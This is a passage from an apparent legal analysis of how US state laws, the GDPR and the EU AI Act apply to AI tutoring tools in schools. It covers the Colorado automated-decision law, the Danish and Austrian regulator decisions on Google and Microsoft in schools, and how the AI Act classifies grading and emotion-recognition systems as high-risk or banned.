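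Other bills would go further. South Carolina's H.B. 5253 would require written consent from parents before a child uses AI, and would let parents sue for damages, which FERPA does not. New York's A.9190 would prohibit most classroom use of AI below ninth grade. Some districts have acted on their own. Wickham (2026) reported in *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* that Los Angeles restricted pupils' access to generative AI at the start of the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed safeguards.

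Most of these measures place the obligations on schools. Education Week (2026) observed in January that state legislation put little emphasis on transparency from technology companies. A Vermont bill, H.B. 650, would address this by requiring education technology companies to register each year and certify that they comply with privacy rules. It had passed one chamber by March.

### Automated decisions in Colorado

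In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by "high-risk" systems. Businesses called it too burdensome, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, S.B. 26-189. The new law drops the earlier duties to assess and manage risk in favour of notices and a right to human review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

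The law applies when software that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, including one on "education enrollment or opportunity". The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Version A falls outside this because choosing the next fractions exercise does not give or deny a student an opportunity. Version B is harder to classify. An ordinary end-of-unit grade probably falls outside too, but the law very probably applies if the school uses the report to decide who enters an advanced maths class.

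In that case the school must tell families beforehand that it uses the software. If the school then refuses a child a place, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The family can ask the school to correct inaccurate personal data. Where "commercially reasonable", the family can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision. Schools that already send FERPA notices may be able to add this information to them.

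The right to correction does not extend to the software's own predictions and scores. A parent could correct a wrong date of birth but could not use this right to change a 22% estimate of mastery that resulted from a misread question. The parent would have to raise that error in the human review or ask for an amendment under FERPA. Families cannot sue under the Colorado law, which only the state attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed.

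Enforcement may not begin on time. In the xAI case, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the 2024 law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on the company's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in early October. The detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October.

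### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

Congress can displace state laws on a subject by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were trying again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation the following month. The order could not repeal state statutes, but it called for a federal bill that would override state AI laws except those on child safety and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exception for purchase and use may matter more to schools, because public schools are arguably part of state government, while a rule about who decides a grade is hardly a child safety rule.

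States did not stop. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found them regulating AI increasingly six months later. Congress and the White House meanwhile discussed several versions of pre-emption:

- A bipartisan House draft of 4 June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
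- That same month, the White House offered to support federal child online safety and age verification laws in exchange for pre-emption, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported. This differs from an exception for state child safety laws, since families would depend on whatever Congress passed.
- A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

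None of these had ended the differences among state laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences to persist after the elections, though a federal standard could follow.

The wording of any federal law would determine which state rules affecting schools remain in force. The House draft would probably leave Oklahoma's law in place because it governs how schools use AI, not how companies build it. Colorado's law is more likely to be overridden because it requires developers to document their systems, including the kinds of training data. SOPIPA and the New York and Illinois contract laws seem least likely to be overridden, since they apply to pupils' data whether or not the software uses AI.

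### Do differing state laws burden vendors too much?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce presented the business case against state rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which it sent to Colorado's attorney general. It objected that the draft rules differed unnecessarily from similar federal and state ones, that companies would see the final version only shortly before it took effect, and that the state had not estimated compliance costs. It asked for at least twelve months to prepare. EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged the state to strengthen the same rules.

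The complaint about timing is fair, but the complaint that state laws diverge is weaker for school software, because the central prohibitions are much the same from state to state. Illinois's bans on targeted advertising, selling data and building profiles for non-school purposes follow California's almost word for word, so a tutoring company that meets one set needs to change little to meet the other. The paperwork differs more, so a small company selling in both New York and Illinois needs two sets of contract documents, which competitors with legal departments can produce more cheaply. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB2256* (2023) proposed replacing the written agreement with promises in the company's terms of service. That would have reduced paperwork but removed the document whose terms a school can negotiate.

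The argument for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which rules protect pupils without depriving them of useful software. States can try different rules and copy those that work. ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) points to Maryland's guidance on vendors as an example for other states. But states learn little from an experiment unless someone measures the result. Virginia's new pilot programme includes evaluation, and a Utah bill, S.B. 322, would allow statewide expansion of its pilots only after an independent evaluation. Colorado learned what businesses disliked about its 2024 law but replaced it without ever enforcing it, so the state never found out whether it would prevent discrimination.

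A federal minimum for school contracts would deal with the duplicated paperwork without ending these trials, because states could add to it. The House draft would not set such a minimum. It would limit state laws on the development of AI models, so a tutoring company would still need separate documents for New York and Illinois.

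## What does European data protection law require of schools and their suppliers?

The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Unlike FERPA, it applies regardless of public funding, and unlike COPPA, it has no age limit, so it protects both a seven-year-old's and a 17-year-old's chats with an AI maths tutor, in private and public schools. As controller, the school must have a legal basis for using the tutor, sign a suitable contract, assess the risks and be able to show a regulator that it has done so. A school can meet these duties only if it can find out what its supplier does with the data, and can stop it. Regulators in Denmark and Austria have examined whether schools can do this with Google and Microsoft.

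### Public task, consent and the age of 13 to 16

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A state school will normally rely on its public task, which must be based on national or EU law, though that law need not mention software. In Denmark, the act on public schools makes municipalities responsible for teaching and requires materials that suit each pupil. In *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, accepted that the act lets municipalities process the data needed to use the materials they choose. It added that the more intrusive the processing, the clearer the law must be.

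For version A of the example tutor, which only gives practice feedback, a school's ordinary duty to teach maths should cover the child's answers and the estimate of mastery. It is a weaker basis for storing every chat, because choosing the next fractions exercise doesn't require a conversation from three years ago. A private school may have no public task, in which case it can rely on its contract with the family or on its legitimate interests, a basis that public authorities cannot use when performing their tasks.

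A school that chooses an AI tutor and relies on its public task does not need a parent's consent under Article 8, whatever the pupil's age. Article 8 lets children consent for themselves at 16 and allows each country to lower the age to as little as 13. Austria chose 14. The article applies only when a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child. The age limit therefore matters if a teacher tells the class to open their own accounts with a consumer chatbot, because the company then deals with each child directly.

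Article 21 lets parents object to public-task processing on grounds specific to their child, although they have no consent to withdraw. The school must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A parent whose child has told the AI tutor about a bereavement might have a good case. Parents can also have errors corrected and request a copy of the data, which the school must normally provide within a month.

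### The contract and the companies behind the tutor

Article 28 of the GDPR expressly requires a written contract between the school and the tutoring company, which FERPA's regulations do not. The contract must describe the data and the purpose and duration of its processing, and must bind the company to act only on the school's documented instructions. The company must also keep the data secure, help the school answer parents' requests, accept audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

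The tutoring company needs the school's permission before it brings in a model company or a hosting company. The school may give general permission in advance, but the tutoring company must then tell the school about each change and give it a chance to object. With version A, a school that objects could have to give up the tutor, since a small company is unlikely to run a separate language model for one school. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators coordinate, advised in 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every company in the chain readily available. A published list of possible model companies, like Khan Academy's, only partly meets that advice.

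Version A fits Article 28 as long as the company uses the chats only to run the tutor for the school. If the company also trains its own models on the chats, that is a separate purpose and needs a separate legal basis.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Version A has at least three, because it evaluates people, processes children's data, and uses new technology. A school should therefore assume that it needs an assessment.

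The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. One risk with version A is that a child mentions violence at home and no adult reads it. The school could ask the company to alert a named member of staff, although the alert would create a sensitive record. If the school cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before using the tutor.

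Few schools have someone who can do this work well. Datatilsynet saw considerable benefit in joint assessments where many controllers use the same system in nearly the same way, and Dutch schools have since negotiated jointly with suppliers. Each controller still has to check whatever it does differently, such as switching on an extra feature.

### Sensitive data and automated decisions

Article 9 gives extra protection to data that reveal health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. The school needs a specific exception to process such data, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Version A does not prompt pupils for these data, but they can type anything into its text box. A pupil who types that she missed the last unit because of her epilepsy has given the company health data. The school can reduce the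 problem by telling pupils what to leave out and by having the company delete chats quickly. The problem would be harder if the company added a feature that flagged likely dyslexia from a child's mistakes, because the tutor would produce health data by design.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the next exercise has no such effect, so version A raises little difficulty. Version B needs more care because its end-of-unit report informs a grade, even though a teacher signs the grade. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a report that teachers routinely copy into the gradebook could count as an automated decision. It is uncertain whether one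 unit grade affects a child significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but a decision about a place at a selective school surely does.

### Sending data abroad

Many model companies are American, and the GDPR lets personal data leave the European Economic Area only if they remain adequately protected. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework provide adequate protection. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. For other companies, the contract usually includes standard clauses approved by the Commission, and the parties must check that the law of the receiving country would not prevent the company from complying with them. If version A's model company is in the United States, the school therefore needs to know its name to check whether it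 has joined the framework or is bound by such clauses.

Cloud contracts often contain vague terms that let the supplier send data abroad in special cases, which creates a further risk. A joint body of Danish municipalities asked the regulator, Datatilsynet, what such terms mean. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports the answer, published in January 2026. A controller that leaves an open-ended term in place is treated as accepting the transfers it allows, and could face criminal liability if they are unlawful. Datatilsynet advised controllers to ask the supplier what the term covers, then forbid the unwanted transfers or have the term removed.

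### Google in Danish schools

The Danish case began in the municipality of Helsingør. The Local (2024) reported that a friend borrowed an eight-year-old boy's school computer and posted a message on YouTube, revealing the boy's name and school. The boy's father complained in 2019 that the school had given his son a YouTube account. The municipality reported the matter to Datatilsynet in 2020, according to the Danish news service DKNyt.

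In September 2021 the regulator ordered Helsingør to assess the risks of using Chromebook laptops and Google Workspace for Education, a package of email, documents and other classroom software. The regulator found the resulting assessment inadequate. According to EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), the municipality had overlooked specific risks in its arrangement with Google, and the contract allowed data to be transferred abroad for technical support without the required protection. On 14 July 2022 the regulator banned Helsingør from processing data with Workspace until it had corrected these problems. The legal scholar Corrales Compagnucci (2024) notes that the municipality had until 3 August to stop the processing and delete data already transferred.

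The regulator upheld the ban on 18 August but suspended it three weeks later, after Helsingør had itself identified further problems. The regulator issued four orders instead, and by late October it had sent the same orders to 52 other municipalities. The municipalities had to rewrite the contract to show where Google acted for its own purposes, map all the data flows, update the impact assessment and set a timetable for fixing any remaining problems.

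KL, the association of Danish municipalities, replied for all 53 municipalities in June 2023, with 32 annexes. Its map showed that Google was a processor for the content pupils created in Workspace, such as documents, but a controller for diagnostic data about how they used it. For the Chromebook's operating system and the Chrome browser, Google was the controller of all the personal data it processed. The municipalities had no contract with Google covering those two products. Google's general terms applied instead, as an agreement between Google and the pupil or the parents.

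On 30 January 2024 Datatilsynet decided that the municipalities could lawfully give Google pupils' data so that it could deliver its services and keep them secure and reliable. They could not lawfully share the data for Google to maintain and improve its products, measure the performance of the operating system and browser, or develop new features for them.

KL had argued that, under the law, computers should be part of every subject, and that products go out of date unless suppliers learn from how people use them. The regulator agreed that classroom tools must develop. But Google sold the operating system and browser to everyone, so improving them also strengthened its market position. The improvements also drew on data from children who had no choice about using the products. Parliament had not foreseen this when it passed the relevant provisions in 1993. Google's engineers worked with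 pseudonymised, aggregated data, which made the processing less intrusive but did not give it a legal basis.

KL also wanted municipalities to be responsible only for disclosing data to run the service, and Google to be responsible for any further use. Datatilsynet rejected this, holding that a municipality must have a legal basis for every purpose it knows about when it discloses the data. This seems right, since the contract provided for the further uses, and a school could otherwise avoid responsibility by not reading it.

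The municipalities had until 1 August 2024 to comply. They could stop the data flows, get Google to give up the disputed purposes, or wait for the Danish parliament to pass a clearer law. According to an answer given to parliament, Google agreed with KL to stop using the data for its own derived purposes, and on 10 July the regulator accepted that this met the order. DKNyt reported that the contract still needed clearer terms.

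After the EDPB's 2024 opinion, Datatilsynet returned to the case to examine the companies outside the EU that process data for Google. Goldschmieding recounts that it seriously criticised 51 municipalities on 29 January 2026. It warned them that they would probably break the law if they did not apply the settings KL had specified, or if those companies could not offer protection equivalent to the EU's. It also remarked that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by assessing the product before buying it. To use a product lawfully, a controller must be able to find out what it does with personal data.

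### Microsoft in an Austrian school

The Austrian case began when the father of a pupil at a state secondary school asked, in August and October 2023, for the data that Microsoft 365 Education held about her. The school gave general information, and Microsoft referred the family to the school. In June 2024 the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb filed two complaints on the pupil's behalf. The first named the school, the regional education directorate, the education ministry and Microsoft Corporation, the American parent company.

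The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, decided the first complaint on 9 October 2025. The ministry had negotiated a framework agreement with Microsoft's European arm, and in 2018 the school had chosen Microsoft from the available cloud services. Austrian law assigns the ministry and the school different duties, but the regulator held that they were joint controllers, because responsibility for a processing operation cannot be divided into separate legal duties. A parent can therefore bring a request to either. The regional directorate had played no part and was not a controller.

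Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was the processor and the parent company only a processor further down the chain. The regulator accepted that Microsoft might be a processor when it only provided the service. But Microsoft also used data for what it called legitimate business activities, including internal reporting and "business modelling", and for those it was a controller. The American parent was responsible because it developed the product and set the company's policies. Microsoft dismissed the document listing these activities as a marketing paper for customers, but admitted in its submission that it processed some data for its business.

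The product had also placed tracking cookies, small files that record a user's behaviour, without the pupil's consent. Neither the school nor the ministry had full information about these cookies. At a hearing in January 2025, which Microsoft did not attend, the ministry could not explain what "business modelling" meant. The regulator had the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the contract negotiations.

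The regulator found that the school, the ministry and Microsoft had all violated the pupil's right of access. It ordered:

- the school and the ministry to give her full information within ten weeks, including what data went to Microsoft
- Microsoft to do the same within four weeks for data it used for its own purposes, explain those purposes in plain language, and state whether it had sent her data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr
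- all three to check within ten weeks for data from unnecessary cookies and delete any they found

The school and ministry could not excuse themselves by saying only Microsoft had the information, because Microsoft was obliged to help them. But they were not responsible for what Microsoft did for its own purposes after receiving the data. The regulator found nothing unlawful in using the product purely for schoolwork.

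Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, according to the case log in noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. noyb (2026) announced in January that the regulator had since decided the second complaint, about the cookies, and given Microsoft four weeks to stop tracking the pupil. The order protects one pupil, so others benefit only if Microsoft changes the product or they complain too.

### Can a school control a large supplier?

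Both regulators found that one company could be a processor for some of the data and a controller for the rest. Neither excused schools on the grounds that their supplier was powerful. Datatilsynet said explicitly that neither a supplier's market position nor the use of a standard product justifies breaking the rules.

A single school nevertheless has little power to meet these duties. noyb describes the school's position as take it or leave it. Although noyb represented the complainant, the regulator's findings support this description, since even a national ministry failed to find out what it had bought. Larger buyers can also take years to comply. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021, and the Commission brought it into compliance only in 2025.

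Google changed its practices in Denmark because 53 municipalities negotiated together while a regulator threatened to make their use of its products unlawful. The change came two years after the ban, and the municipalities carried the legal risk throughout. Iceland's regulator also held the customer liable, and EDPB's *Icelandic SA* reports that it fined the municipality of Kópavogur about €20,000 for its use of Google Workspace for Education. Austria's approach of ordering the supplier to explain its practices seems fairer where only the supplier has the information, but it depends on the decision surviving Microsoft's appeal.

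The small company behind version A should be easier to negotiate with, since losing one district could hurt it. It will readily agree not to use the chats for its own purposes. But it buys its language model from a much larger company, probably on standard terms, so it can't promise the school more than those terms allow.

### The Commission's guidance for teachers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026), which revise a first edition from 2022, are non-binding and meant for teachers and school leaders. The Commission launched them on 5 March 2026 with three other sets of guidelines on digital education, according to ETUCE's *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026).

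In their short account of the GDPR, schools are controllers, must explain their use of data in language children understand, and must assess high-risk systems before using them. The lists of questions are more useful. A teacher should know what data a tool collects, keep sensitive or identifying information out of it, and consider whether families who object can have an alternative. A school should ask whether it can restrict the tool's privacy settings and whether there is a clear process for handling complaints.

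Another question in the guidelines is whether the school can confirm that all its AI tools comply with the GDPR. After the Austrian case, many schools would have to answer no. The European Commission warns that technology companies can have more control over educational data than the schools that generate them, and suggests taking the questions to ministries and local authorities as well as suppliers. It does not tell a school what to do if nobody can answer. Datatilsynet has a stricter and clearer rule that a school may not use a product it cannot explain.

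### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. This bill is separate from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026, and it changes nothing for schools unless the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both adopt it. None of it is specific to education, but several parts would affect pupils.

Some of it would reduce paperwork. Common EU lists of when an impact assessment is necessary would replace national ones. Controllers would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Other parts could weaken families' position. Controllers could refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, and a school might try to use this to refuse a parent who wants chat logs for a dispute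 over grades.

Under the proposal, information would also not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. If version A's tutoring company removed a child's name before passing on a question, the model company could argue that the GDPR did not apply to its copy. That argument would be strong if the question contained nothing but a fractions problem, but much weaker for a chat full of personal details.

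## When does the EU AI Act treat a tutoring system as high-risk?

The EU AI Act regulates AI tutors as products, and its strictest requirements apply only to systems with certain purposes. The European Commission currently treats a tutor that helps to set grades as high-risk, but not one that only gives practice feedback. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers and the schools that use them will have extra duties from December 2027. Software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices is already illegal in schools, with narrow exceptions. The GDPR applies to any AI tutor that handles a pupil's data, whether or not it is high-risk.

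### The four uses in Annex III

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, border control and education. Point 3 lists the four education uses, which Limante, a legal officer at the European Commission's AI Office, quotes in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (2026). The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

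| Point | Purpose of the system | Example inside | Example outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | To decide admission or access to institutions, or assign people to them | Software that evaluates applications to a school | A chatbot that explains how to apply |
| 3(b) | To evaluate learning outcomes | Software that marks tests and proposes grades | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the learner uses |
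| 3(c) | To assess what level of education a person will receive or can access | Software that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs | A tool that studies national trends in what pupils go on to study |
| 3(d) | To monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that looks for signs of cheating in a live exam | A plagiarism checker for homework |

Recital 56, in the AI Act's preamble, explains that such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living. Point 3 applies to public and private institutions, from nurseries to adult education. EU countries run their own school systems, but they cannot reclassify a product, so an AI tutor has the same status in Poland and Portugal.

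A teacher's involvement does not take a system off the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission argues that only the system's intended purpose decides whether it is on the list. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by adding it. Oklahoma's law, by contrast, lets a school use AI in grading as long as it is not the primary basis for the grade.

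### The filter mechanism and profiling

Article 6(3) lets some listed systems out of the high-risk class because they do not materially influence decisions about people. The provider judges for itself whether its product meets at least one of four conditions, which cover systems meant for:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improving finished human work, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording
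- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a usually generous teacher marking one group harshly
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating and indexing the documents in an application

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. It considers scoring or ranking people to be more than a procedural task, and making a specific recommendation about a pupil to be more than preparation for the teacher's decision. A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts. A program that only averages a teacher's marks can qualify for the filter, but not if it belongs to a larger system that also marks the work.

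The filter can never exempt a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, under which grouping pupils by age is not necessarily profiling, but estimating that a child has a 79% chance of knowing how to add fractions is. The filter is therefore little use to companies whose listed software assesses individual pupils. According to the draft, listed education systems will often profile people.

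One example in the draft is hard to reconcile with this rule. A supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online exam and asks an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves work a human has already finished. But the system evaluates the student's behaviour, which looks like profiling, and the supervisor's work isn't finished when they only suspect cheating. A company that relied on this example would be taking a risk.

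### Formative and summative evaluation

For AI tutors, the most important distinction in the draft concerns point 3(b). The European Commission limits it to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a formal unit of teaching. This includes intermediate marks that count towards a final grade. Formative evaluation falls outside. The draft names three kinds of product that should not be high-risk:

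- adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of the material
- intelligent tutoring systems that give personalised feedback
- learning analytics platforms that track pupils' progress and report it to teachers

No grade depends on version A of the example tutor, so under the draft it is not high-risk.

Even if version A profiles the child by estimating her mastery, that alone does not make it high-risk. The Act's rule that profiling systems are always high-risk applies only to systems that Annex III already lists. The rule removes an exception for those systems and does not add to the list, which the Commission regards as exhaustive. If point 3 of the annex does not cover version A, the system needs no exception.

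### Does an adaptive tutor "steer the learning process"?

Point 3(b) covers systems meant to judge what pupils have learned, expressly including cases where the results are "used to steer the learning process". The words "formative" and "summative" do not appear in point 3. Version A steers learning in the ordinary sense, because it judges whether a child can add fractions and uses the answer to decide what she does next.

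The European Commission's draft treats the phrase about steering inconsistently. The Commission omits it from its list of the four uses in paragraph 209, but returns to the idea in paragraph 221, where it explains that evaluation results may be used to personalise what a pupil studies next, for example by recommending remedial modules or more advanced content. Yet in paragraph 224 it places adaptive systems outside the high-risk class.

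The Commission could reconcile these passages by pointing to paragraph 222, according to which summative evaluation can also steer learning. If a pupil fails an end-of-year test and the school moves her to a remedial course, the test has both produced a result and steered her education. On this reading, the phrase in the Act describes one use of a formal evaluation, and not every choice of exercise counts as a formal evaluation.

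The purpose of the list supports the Commission's narrower reading. Recital 56 concerns systems that may shape a person's education and career, and it mentions evaluating learning outcomes but not steering the learning process. A badly chosen fractions exercise is unlikely to shape either, partly because the software soon gets more evidence. In the earlier example, a misread question cut the estimate of a child's mastery to about 22%, but one correct answer would raise it to about 62% under the same assumptions. The wider reading would also cover most adaptive practice software in schools, although the Commission describes the list as limited and proportionate.

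The wording of the Act favours the wider reading. The phrase about steering is in the Annex itself, and a recital can help interpret the Annex but cannot override it. The phrase adds little on the Commission's reading, since point 3(c) already covers many of the systems that decide which course or level a pupil should move to. It makes more sense if it also covers steering within a course. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, includes steering learning processes among the Act's high-risk uses, but only in passing, in an article about universities that predates the draft.

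Small errors can also add up. Colonna describes a system that recommends remedial maths after a student's results dip, without accounting for the student's recent illness. If an AI tutor kept an 11-year-old on easy exercises for a term, she might never see the material she needed for the next test, and her grade could suffer even though the software did not assign it.

Paragraph 227 creates a similar difficulty under point 3(c). The Commission includes systems that use a pupil's current knowledge of a subject to choose the most suitable course, programme or "training module", and so support a "personalised learning pathway". If version A decides when a child moves from fractions to decimals, it might be choosing a module, but the draft does not specify how large a module must be.

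In the examples, a learning companion for pupils with conditions such as dyslexia or autism falls outside point 3(b). It creates personalised learning pathways and informs the teacher's lessons, but its provider does not intend it to determine grades or assess learning. A tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes falls within point 3(c). Version A is closer to the companion as long as it chooses exercises within a unit that the teacher has set. The case for treating it as outside the high-risk category would be weaker if the system, rather than the teacher, decided which pupils were ready for more advanced units.

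The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail for the choice of individual exercises, because it fits the list's purpose. If the wider reading were correct, version A would move from outside the high-risk class to inside it, because it profiles the child and so could not use the filter.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the guidelines are not binding, although national regulators are likely to follow them. A company that relies on them would be fairly safe from its regulator but could still lose in court.

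The guidelines also seem to be unfinished. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to 24 November, does not mention a final version. The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by quoting point 3(b) in full, explaining what the phrase about steering covers, and saying when choosing content counts as choosing a level.

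### Version B and other school products

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a help page for companies, repeats an example from the draft that closely matches version B, the tutor whose end-of-unit report informs grades. In the example, a learning assistant produces a report after each unit with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The assistant's work is mostly formative, but it is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to inform pupils' grades. Version B is therefore high-risk too, and the filter does not apply because its report evaluates an individual child.

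The vendor might try to avoid high-risk classification by stating in the instructions that teachers must not use the report for grading. The draft's focus on intended purpose somewhat supports this argument, but the example refers to what the teacher does with the report, so it is unclear how much an instruction can achieve. The instruction would be more convincing if the report listed the skills a pupil should practise next, and is unlikely to help if the report gives each pupil a mark out of 100.

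A language app that a pupil chooses to use at home is outside point 3(b) even if it tests her constantly. It could become high-risk if it led to a certificate that public authorities recognise. If her school required her to use the app, it would still fall outside point 3(b) as long as it gave only formative feedback.

A placement test is high-risk under point 3(c) if a school uses it to sort incoming pupils into maths classes by level. This is true even if teachers can overrule the result, because a wrong recommendation can still restrict what a child gets to learn. The test might also fall under point 3(a), which the European Commission interprets as covering the assignment of pupils to courses within a school. A tool that suggests courses to a pupil based on the interests she describes is outside point 3(c) if it is meant for her and not for the school.

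Exam proctoring software is high-risk under point 3(d) when it both monitors pupils and detects prohibited behaviour during a supervised test that counts. Checking homework for plagiarism falls outside point 3(d) because the pupil did the work unsupervised and the software examines it afterwards. By the same reasoning, software meant to detect whether a chatbot wrote an essay is also probably outside point 3(d), although a false accusation could lose a pupil her grade just as easily as one made during an exam. The detector might still fall under point 3(b) if its provider intended the result to affect the mark.

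### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions in education or at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems such as version C, which infers boredom or frustration from webcam images.

The Act's examples of emotions do not include boredom, but the list is not exhaustive and the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* includes among its examples of banned practices a school using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example. Software may detect that a child is frowning but may not infer from this that she is frustrated.

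The vendor could reply that version C uses the inference only to choose a more interesting exercise and never to grade the child. The Commission does allow emotion recognition in role-play exercises, such as training for actors, if the results cannot affect a person's evaluation or certification. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, argues more generally that the ban applies only where the output can affect the learner's legal or factual situation. This reading would not help the vendor much, because changing what the child studies changes her situation. The Commission also attaches no such condition to its example about attention.

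The Commission limits the ban on inferring pupils' emotions to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, posture, voice and the way a person types. An AI tutor may therefore infer frustration from a pupil's words, such as "I hate this", but not from her hitting the keys harder. Both signals come from the same keyboard, so a company would have to check which of them its software uses.

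The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A vendor might therefore claim that its camera detects tiredness and not boredom. If the claim were true, the camera could be lawful under Article 5, but the vendor would need to show that the software does not treat signs of boredom as tiredness. The school would still need a good reason under the GDPR to film children while they study.

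Article 5(1)(f) may ban exam software that infers a student's intentions. The article mentions only emotions, but the European Commission reads it as covering intentions too, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them. Kupiec warns that the ban could therefore cover software that reports a pupil's "likely intent to glance off-screen". The Commission allows software to track a student's eyes to detect unauthorised material, provided it does not also look for anxiety. A vendor is safer if its software reports where a student looked and a person decides why.

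The medical and safety exceptions are both narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses only if the system is a certified medical device. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition that assists students with autism or improves accessibility for those who are blind or deaf. It rejects systems that monitor pupils' general well-being or motivation, and even those meant to detect depression. The safety exception covers systems that protect life and health, but not property. For either exception, the school must show that the system is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. Version C qualifies for neither because its purpose is to keep children interested in maths. A system that qualifies is still high-risk under the biometrics section of Annex III.

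The Act's preamble explains the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces by citing serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If that were the main reason, better technology might one day justify lifting the ban. Kupiec argues that schools' power over pupils, who cannot easily refuse or challenge such monitoring, is the more important reason. The scope of the ban supports this view. A call centre is allowed to use the technology to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees', although it is no more reliable for customers than for employees.

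### AI used on pupils and AI used by pupils

Some of the European Commission's examples fit the summary that the Act covers AI that schools use on pupils but not AI that pupils use themselves. Admissions software is high-risk, while a study app that a pupil chooses for herself usually is not.

A more accurate test than who uses the system is whether the provider intends a school to use its output to decide a pupil's place, level or grade, or to detect cheating in an exam. Pupils use version B themselves, but it is high-risk because of what the teacher does with its report. Schools use plagiarism checkers and learning analytics on pupils, but the draft puts both outside point 3. It also excludes cameras that look for bullying in corridors, although these could be high-risk under the biometrics section if they identify people.

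The summary also omits the parts of the Act that apply to all AI systems, including a chatbot that a child uses at home. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a vulnerability such as their age.

The Act does little about how well a chatbot teaches. Colonna expects chatbots that answer students' questions to count as limited-risk, so the main requirement for them would be transparency. A chatbot would not become high-risk even if an 11-year-old copied its answers all year and learned almost nothing.

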